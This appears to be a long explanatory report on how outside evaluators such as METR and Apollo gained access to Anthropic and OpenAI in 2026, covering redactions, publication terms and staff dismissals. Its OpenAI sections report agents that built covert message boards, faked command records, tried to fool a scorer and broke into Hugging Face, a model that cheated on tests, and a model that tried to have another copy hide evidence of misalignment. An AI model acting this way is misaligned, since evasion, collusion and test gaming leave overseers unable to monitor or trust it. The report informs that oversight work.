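In May, METR tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026. As of 20 November, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, which lists its exercises, showed no second joint round. It listed the pilot and one later exercise, dated August to October 2026, which appears to be METR's investigation of Anthropic.

METR had meanwhile proposed better terms to developers. In October it asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Such openness would address one of the pilot's main faults.

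Companies were also making separate arrangements with assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. These arrangements may give assessors a closer view of each company than the pilot did. But they take place at different times and on different terms, so they will be difficult to combine into the regular judgement of the whole industry that METR set out to produce in 2025. Google and Meta, whose agents METR studied in the pilot, are not part of these arrangements.

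## Assessors inside Anthropic, August to November 2026

METR worked at Anthropic under two separate arrangements in 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, its researchers studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had also started giving a METR team the kind of access its employees have, to assess the company's risks more generally. The two arrangements overlapped for two weeks but had different terms, especially on what METR could publish. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who responded to the first study, wrote in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat that the study had begun well before the second arrangement and was separate from it.

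### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

According to McCandlish, the company started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. METR asked whether the capabilities of Anthropic's internal models were growing faster than before, and how much of any increase was due to AI. It also looked for bottlenecks, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that might stop the acceleration.

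According to its report, as quoted by thezvi, METR saw material including test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models, the computing power it used in each area, its spending on AI agents, staff surveys, and records of which employees had contributed to which advances. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, on topics agreed beforehand that excluded the most sensitive matters. Two Anthropic researchers met METR's team often, collected data for it and commented on the analysis. METR believed that nobody at the company knew more than they did about measuring this kind of acceleration. Their help probably prevented many misreadings, but it also meant that METR learned to interpret the data partly from employees of the company it was assessing. According to Brinsa, METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions.

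METR estimated Anthropic's speedup at 1.9 times, above the 1.7 the company had given in the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, because METR included newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October. With only the released models, thezvi notes, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, with the Claude Mythos model, and had otherwise kept its old pace. The newer data made a lasting change look more likely.

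### How firm the figure of 1.9 is

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI developed to combine results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of models or its assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. That assumption matters because the index infers ability from the share of tasks a model completes. If most tasks in a test are about equally hard, a small gain in ability can raise the score sharply once models reach that level. The same jump in score would indicate a much larger gain if the tasks ranged from easy to very hard. Other assumptions about difficulty give estimates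 from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that METR thinks most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

A figure of 1.1 would mean that Anthropic had hardly accelerated, so the benchmark evidence is weaker than the headline figure suggests. METR concluded overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It based this judgement on everything it had seen, including evidence it could not publish.

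METR also gave reasons why the benchmark result might be too high. The index measures tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, in which case a return to its normal pace would look like an acceleration.

### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the acceleration. It estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup by October 2026, but called this estimate very uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the company's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup was due to AI.

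The share matters because Anthropic's early warning threshold concerns the acceleration that AI causes, and a company can also double its pace by other means. Suppose the old pace is 1, the new pace is 2, and the causes simply add up. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without the additional AI help the pace would be:

2 − 0.8 = 1.2

So the additional AI help makes research about 1.67 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). If AI's share were 60%, still a majority, the figure would be about 1.43 (2 ÷ 1.4). The full effect of AI is larger than either number, because Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI before October 2025. But even if everyone accepts the benchmark estimate, a doubled pace doesn't show whether AI has doubled it.

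The staff's own estimates were far higher. In informal Slack polls, where employees voted with emoji, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. That was double the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into their answers, and making employees faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

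An invented project shows how large the gap can be. Suppose it takes 12 weeks, of which staff spend 6 writing code and 6 waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast, that part falls to half a week, and the whole project takes 6.5 weeks:

12 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 1.85

So each programmer's gain could be twelvefold while the company moves a little under twice as fast. But faster coding can also change which experiments people run. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Some of the extra experiments will lead to advances that researchers would otherwise have missed, and others will yield nothing.

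Most, but not all, of the METR team members who worked on the assessment accepted the estimate of about two. According to thezvi, the team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. This is mildly reassuring, because people tend to check a result less carefully when they expected it.

METR was even less certain about the future. It saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, so it thought there was a significant risk of still faster acceleration. But its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information, and it said it was not confident in its conclusion. Outside experts in computing or training data could have helped a lot, but Anthropic redacted the analysis they would have needed.

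### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the public version. METR writes that it was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

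Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish gave the same reason and added that helping other developers go faster would increase the risk that worried METR. He called the decision a trade-off and thought Anthropic had decided correctly, though it was still weighing the arguments.

This is a serious argument when the secret is a method. If Anthropic had found a way to train models with half the computing power, publishing it would help every competitor, including careless ones. But McCandlish also said the details were commercially sensitive, and both reasons would justify many of the same redactions. A reader can't tell whether a particular passage was removed to slow down a dangerous race or to protect Anthropic's lead in it, and many of the redactions probably did both.

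METR wrote that, because of the redactions, the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. By METR's own account, the report falls short of Cotra's standard, under which outsiders would need to trust an evaluator's honesty but not its scientific judgement. Even an honest team could have weighed the evidence badly, and nobody outside the two organisations could correct the mistake.

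A second reader could reduce this problem without helping any competitor. thezvi suggests that Congress should see the full report, by subpoena if necessary. Alternatively, a second assessor bound by the same secrecy rules could read the 100 pages and say publicly whether the conclusions followed. The January 2026 audit proposal similarly includes an oversight body that sometimes repeats an audit.

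It is unclear which result Anthropic would have preferred. When METR published, the company was preparing for an initial public offering later that month, which the Associated Press said could be the largest ever. Investors might well be pleased that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before. But the finding was also awkward for Anthropic, because its chief executive was calling for a slowdown and METR thought the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

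### From Amodei's pledge to six people with laptops

The second arrangement began on 12 September, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could catch up. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in the leading companies and named METR as a suitable one. Anthropic committed to doing this, and later that month it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

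On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". It said it wants to answer publicly for its decisions but can't publish all the relevant information, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. Anthropic hopes this will let evaluators understand its systems as well as the company does.

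Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report. Assessors who work in the office may hear about documents they wouldn't have known to request if they received only what the company chose to send.

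METR is the only assessor with this much access. Anthropic is developing three tiers, which Reuters describes as follows.

| Tier | What the assessor sees | What the assessor may publish | Assessor named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrowly defined investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Anything, subject to redactions that the assessor may dispute in public | None |
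| Third | Roughly what an employee sees | Much the same as in the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It had already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review. Until then, SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish. That is hard to reconcile with SecureBio's own rule that developers may not hide unfavourable results, because Anthropic could hide them by refusing permission, without redacting anything.

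### What METR may see and say

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question the redactions as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. This is a considerable improvement on the terms for the acceleration study, in which Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public, and a bigger one on those for METR's review of the misalignment section of the August risk report, because Anthropic could have vetoed that review. Jurkovic and colleagues published the review five days after the announcement, but explained that they had been engaged before it and expected different terms in future.

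The improvement depends on how narrow the categories are. They cover customer data, legally privileged information (such as advice from the company's lawyers) and model architecture (the design of the network inside a model). Press reports differ on what the categories restrict. Reuters writes that the three kinds of information "will remain off limits" to METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, an earlier version of the Reuters story, and UA.News both present them as grounds for redacting METR's publications. The difference matters because an assessor can use information it has read to reach a conclusion, even if it may not publish that information.

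The difference matters most for architecture. In its joint assessment of four companies, METR relied partly on information about architecture to argue that models had to write down any long reasoning and that monitors could therefore read it. If Anthropic built a model that could do much more of its reasoning without writing it down, assessors without access to the design might have to infer this from tests, and they would have less reason to trust monitoring than they had in the spring. Anthropic has a commercial interest in protecting its designs, but an exclusion that kept METR from reading about them would weaken one of the main arguments for thinking its models are safe.

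Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors place permanent examiners in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against the arrangement, because large banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argues that six researchers would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents and would miss whatever they had no time to read, but he would still rather have the arrangement than not. John Strand, who owns another security company, was delighted by it and hopes it becomes standard.

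Krell is surely right that six people can't review everything. They can choose a few important questions and pursue them to the end, as METR did in its eleven weeks on acceleration, but a clean report would mean only that they had found nothing where they looked. Another weakness in the comparison with banks is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't dismiss them, whereas Anthropic chose METR and offered the access voluntarily.

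### METR's proposals and the bargaining before them

METR published its own proposals the day before Anthropic's announcement. They covered private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

Anthropic's terms seem to meet the request on redactions, because they allow METR to say that the company removed something and that METR disagrees. The absence of a veto removes the most obvious cause of delay, although a company can still take weeks to decide what it wants redacted. The acceleration report appeared quickly, seven days after the work ended.

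Private interviews are less certain. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues. This is helpful, but it is not a promise of confidentiality, and people don't usually expect what they tell a colleague to stay hidden from their manager. An employee who thinks a release was reckless may want such a promise before saying so. The 15 or so interviews in the acceleration study had a wide scope, but it was agreed in advance.

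Anthropic's earlier terms were apparently worse. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared that findings might leak trade secrets. A person familiar with the matter said that Anthropic had recently become more open in the negotiations. Another, who knew of the companies' past dealings with evaluators, said that the main difficulty was information that is both valuable intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks. Most of what Anthropic removed from the acceleration report three weeks later fits that description. The new terms limit such redactions, but METR wrote that report under the old terms, so it doesn't show how Anthropic will apply the new ones.

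METR negotiated from a fairly strong position for a nonprofit, although it does need the access. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months, and it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, so Anthropic couldn't threaten its income. The companies' fear of leaks has some basis, because METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models. In the other, they systematically probed its public-facing infrastructure. METR believes they got no sensitive information either time. Thieves also have reason to target an assessor that holds another company's secrets, which is a good argument for having the six researchers work on Anthropic's machines.

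### Accenture as a paid assessor

Anthropic's other early choice of assessor was Faculty, a very different organization that is the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. In September Anthropic announced that it was working with Faculty on evaluations of its models, adversarial testing (attempts to make a model misbehave) and assessments of whether models behave as intended. Anthropic pays Accenture and also does other business with it.

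Anthropic wrote in its October announcement that evaluators need independence, meaning they shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the financial part of this. Whether Accenture does depends on what counts as dependence. The fee for testing Anthropic's models is probably such a tiny part of Accenture's revenue that losing the contract would matter little. Accenture's other business with Anthropic is more of a concern, because a harsh report might damage a commercial relationship worth far more than the fee.

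Arthur Andersen's consulting work for Enron created the same problem, and the January audit proposal would bar auditors from such work. The AI Evaluator Forum's September open letter objects to funding that could end because of an unflattering report. An ordinary commercial contract doesn't prevent this, because the client can decline to renew it without giving a reason.

There are still arguments for using Accenture. Very few people can test frontier models, and charities can't pay for all the testing the companies need. A big consulting firm can hire, train and vet staff on a scale that METR can't, which might resolve Krell's complaint about numbers. Much of the work Anthropic describes is also help with its own testing, which companies normally pay for. If Faculty's testers find a way past a safeguard and Anthropic fixes the safeguard, the public benefits no matter who paid the testers.

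The payment matters much more if Anthropic cites Accenture's work as independent evidence that its models are safe. Anthropic lists Accenture, SecureBio and METR together as evaluators, but says its partnerships with evaluators other than METR are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. So Accenture, the assessor with the closest commercial ties to Anthropic, has less freedom to publish than METR. Anthropic is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents broke into in July.

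## OpenAI: from short tests before release to embedded assessors

OpenAI has let outsiders see more and more of its work since 2025, but it has been slower to give up control over what they publish. METR began by testing finished models shortly before their release. In the summer of 2026 a few researchers spent days inside the company, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for longer assessments.

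### Tests before release

Before it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of the model and some of its own test results. According to OpenAI, testers for biological and cyber risks got versions with and without safeguards, and several groups could read the model's chain of thought. METR had AI systems review this reasoning. They found many cases of cheating, but METR thought GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" from METR made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading, although the answers came from the company whose model was being tested.

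METR concluded that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create a danger of automated AI research or a model copying itself and running beyond anyone's control. In November 2025, it judged a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to be a low-risk improvement of this kind.

OpenAI controlled what METR could publish about these tests. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released require assessors to get its written approval before they publish anything. Confidential information includes the terms of the agreement and the output of any model that is still unreleased on the proposed publication date. This arrangement would work worst if alarming results persuaded OpenAI to hold a model back, because the results would then stay confidential unless OpenAI chose to release them.

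OpenAI offers all its assessors payment or free use of its models, and says that no payment depends on the results. It also says it reviews their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. When it reviewed METR's GPT-5 report, it removed details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had sent it on 1 August. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that none of the removals affected the conclusions. Still, readers can't judge the assurances without the checklist details.

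METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on similar terms and published a summary on 26 June 2026 that doesn't give the length of the test. OpenAI supplied the final model, a version without guardrails, the raw chain of thought, and updated answers to questions from METR's joint assessment of four companies. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

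The measurement then depended on how METR counted the cheating. For example, a model might attempt ten long tasks, solve three honestly, cheat on four and fail at three. Its success rate would be 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those four attempts are excluded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. METR's estimates for the real model varied much more widely.

| How the tester counts cheating | Invented example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval |
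|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 3 of 10 (30%) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 3 of 6 (50%) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | 7 of 10 (70%) | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

The middle interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so the company's results partly replaced METR's own failed measurement.

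METR focused on what the model could do. To assess how the model behaved, METR relied on its own observations and on incidents that OpenAI disclosed, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents, because this suggested that it would also catch worse ones. However, if future models seem to misbehave less, they might have learned to hide it. METR wrote that a traditional test before release can't rule this out, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

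METR also warned against treating the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the text only for confidential material, and it changed no conclusions after that review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

According to OpenAI, 26 June was also the day one of its models first gained administrator access to Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. Two weeks later, OpenAI's agents used Artifactory to organise their attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI then let in three outside investigators: Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August,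 sets out their findings and the terms of their investigation.

They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data. OpenAI chose the period they could study, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement listed seven questions about the agents' instructions, actions and reasoning. OpenAI had added one of them, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, and the company's plans to prevent another. According to The Decoder, METR had said in July that a full investigation, including of how training produced the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

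OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR had secured the right to describe the terms, and according to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. For example, the private version had more than a hundred direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the rest.

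The investigators reconstructed the attack in detail. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software through Artifactory, and one of them found that it could leave messages there by creating folders with long names. Over five days, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way.

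Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted it and passed, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented this check, but the agents spent days looking for ways to fool it by tampering with their targets, the records of their own actions, or the scorer. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

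The investigators' return visits mattered a great deal. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit with about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. A sample chosen this way can show how agents attacked, but not what other agents were doing. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and eventually provided about 1,300 transcripts. The team learned only on the third visit that "PHASEONE", which it had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

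METR also checked whether the larger set was complete. It picked 100 messages at random from the board, looked for the agents that had written them, and used the results to estimate that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. This is better than accepting OpenAI's word, although OpenAI had supplied both sets of data.

The agents had also tampered with the records. In more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent had faked the record of a command so that it appeared to run one command while actually running another. The fakes METR found were small and obvious tests of the technique. METR acknowledged that a good enough fake might leave no trace, but expected that if such fakes existed, it would also have seen attempts of middling quality.

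Three people couldn't read all this in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and these agents produced well over a thousand pages. The same model had also taken part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary with the same title, puts its share at roughly 5% of the activity. METR doesn't claim that the AI analysts were neutral or even very competent. It found some of their errors, expects that others remain, and thinks their biases probably influenced its own impressions. The basic counts are easy to check in other ways, but the findings about the motives of the agents under investigation depend more on the analysts' judgement.

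The main model in the attack was unreleased and OpenAI had shut it down, so the investigators couldn't test it. OpenAI has also said publicly that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, several weeks before METR published reassuring remarks about OpenAI's monitoring. METR had tested one model through an interface that returned answers to its requests, so it could hardly have discovered what thousands of agents were doing in training.

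METR knew that harsh treatment in its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and it wrote that this had affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its substantive claims. The risk of bias is probably greatest in the report's tone and emphasis, which METR partly changed in response to OpenAI's comments.

### A pilot under escort

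Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a separate pilot of embedded assessment. CNA reports that the two could study internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

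OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got only a broad summary, on 22 October, and OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it. METR and Redwood had seen much more than a tester does before a release, but unlike in some earlier evaluations, they had no right to disclose the redactions. They said they expected more openness in future.

### Altman's pledge and three dismissals

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 12 September that the company would follow Anthropic in embedding outside evaluators. He promised them "employee-like access", and critics have quoted the phrase back at him ever since.

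About three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak link their dismissals to their contact with assessors. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in the Indian Express article *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that people are losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

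Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers' open letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI fired her over her access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

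OpenAI says all three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

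The two sides agree on more than their public statements suggest. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's first report, in which people familiar with the matter said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Contact with outsiders was therefore apparently part of OpenAI's case. The two sides dispute whether anyone shared something improper and whether that was the true reason for the firings. OpenAI has not said publicly what the researchers allegedly shared, and METR declined to comment, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute.

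Whoever is right, the dismissals could make assessments harder. The Hugging Face investigators talked in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who explained how the company had assembled its data. Balesni says that his former colleagues are now afraid to speak and worry that OpenAI will search their phones for messages to outsiders, according to CNBC (2026). If employees don't know what their colleagues were fired for, it is safest for them to tell an assessor as little as possible. Even if its account is accurate, OpenAI could reduce this problem by publishing rules on what staff may discuss.

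### The November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with three evaluation groups, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and with Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs.

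| Assessor | What it will study | Team and extent | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and records, monitoring systems, approved staff | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run first; a second assessment, of monitoring, agreed in preliminary form | Versions of the model from that run, records of its training and tests, monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
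| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | First phase covers tests made after the main training | OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Goodfire | The inside of models during training, to find faults and improve alignment | Embedded researchers using Goodfire's own platform | Model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings published as the work proceeds |

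*Based on thezvi, ITPro and Boise State Public Radio.*

METR's part is the most promising for independence. METR thinks bad habits such as cheating may arise during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments within the training run, though OpenAI chose the run. It also sees the model during training, which a test before release doesn't allow. METR is taking on this work with fewer than 50 full-time staff, by CNBC's count, while six of its people work inside Anthropic.

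Goodfire's role is closer to what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation, where outsiders supply skills that the company lacks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI's own researchers are the "primary audience". thezvi thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it is a weak check on the company's judgement.

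### Apollo's conditions

Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not tried it while OpenAI used them internally, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. One report will cover the first claim, and the other report will cover the remaining three.

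OpenAI can limit what Apollo sees and what it says. It may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unflattering, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Likewise, OpenAI may redact the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because it dislikes the conclusion, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can check. These terms are clearly better than those of the summer pilot, under which the researchers couldn't mention redactions at all.

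The terms on talking to employees are much more restrictive. Apollo may talk freely only to employees on a list approved by OpenAI, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. The list offers approved employees some protection, since OpenAI could hardly object to them talking to Apollo. But an employee with a serious complaint may not be on it, in which case Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before discussing the complaint.

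Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it in its own name or Apollo confirms it by other means. Suppose an approved engineer mentions that a team switched off a monitor for nine days. Apollo could search the monitoring records for a gap and publish what it found. If the records were missing or Apollo could not access them, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. OpenAI might confirm the story, which would give readers an official admission, and that is better evidence than an anonymous remark. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but could not report that the monitor had been switched off.

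There is a sensible reason for such a rule, since engineers can be wrong about what other teams do, and a report based on gossip would be unfair to the company and mislead the public. But OpenAI also learns from a request for attestation that somebody has talked. When only a few approved people know about a monitor, it would not be hard to guess who, and after the October dismissals an employee might well think about that before talking.

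### Whether this is "employee-like access"

Critics say it plainly isn't. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes. She said only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She asked people to imagine being an employee who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues. Korbak called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning.

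thezvi is more favourable to the programme but agrees that it doesn't meet the pledge. He praises the choice of assessors and their questions, and points out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do this. What worries him is that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's stronger promise. He hopes the programme is a bridge towards that promise.

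OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and help establish good practice. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and have a process for getting statements on what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the access as deep and said it covers the tools and models most important for assessing timely safety claims.

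OpenAI is right that there is no industry standard, and Anthropic had said the same in September. Access to source code and training records also goes far beyond what METR had for GPT-5. But the critics are holding OpenAI to its own chief executive's words, which can be understood without an industry standard. An ordinary employee can read internal discussions and ask a colleague a question without getting permission. Anthropic had no standard to follow either, but it had already given METR's team laptops and encouraged its own staff to talk to them as colleagues.

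Assessors and the company's critics may soon get information through a lawsuit. California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. That is an allegation, but a court can order OpenAI to hand over documents, and the company couldn't refuse on the ground that they fell outside an assessment's agreed scope.

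## Government testers: the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test OpenAI's models but can't order the company to hand anything over. They get models before release only because developers agree to provide them. As state bodies, they have public money and secret intelligence that a nonprofit such as METR lacks, but they also answer to politicians.

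### Origins and agreements

Both institutes date from November 2023, when the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, argued that AI companies could not "mark their own homework". The UK institute grew out of a taskforce that the government set up that April with an initial £100 million. The institute says its technical team had more than 30 researchers by May 2024. In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

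The US institute started with much less, receiving $10 million in March 2024. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency within the Commerce Department. The Biden administration asked for more money, but Congress made further cuts. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in October 2026.

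The UK and US governments agreed in April 2024 to test models together. They published joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes OpenAI as one of the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with both institutes. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that CAISI, the US institute, had also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Under these agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

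### No legal right to a model

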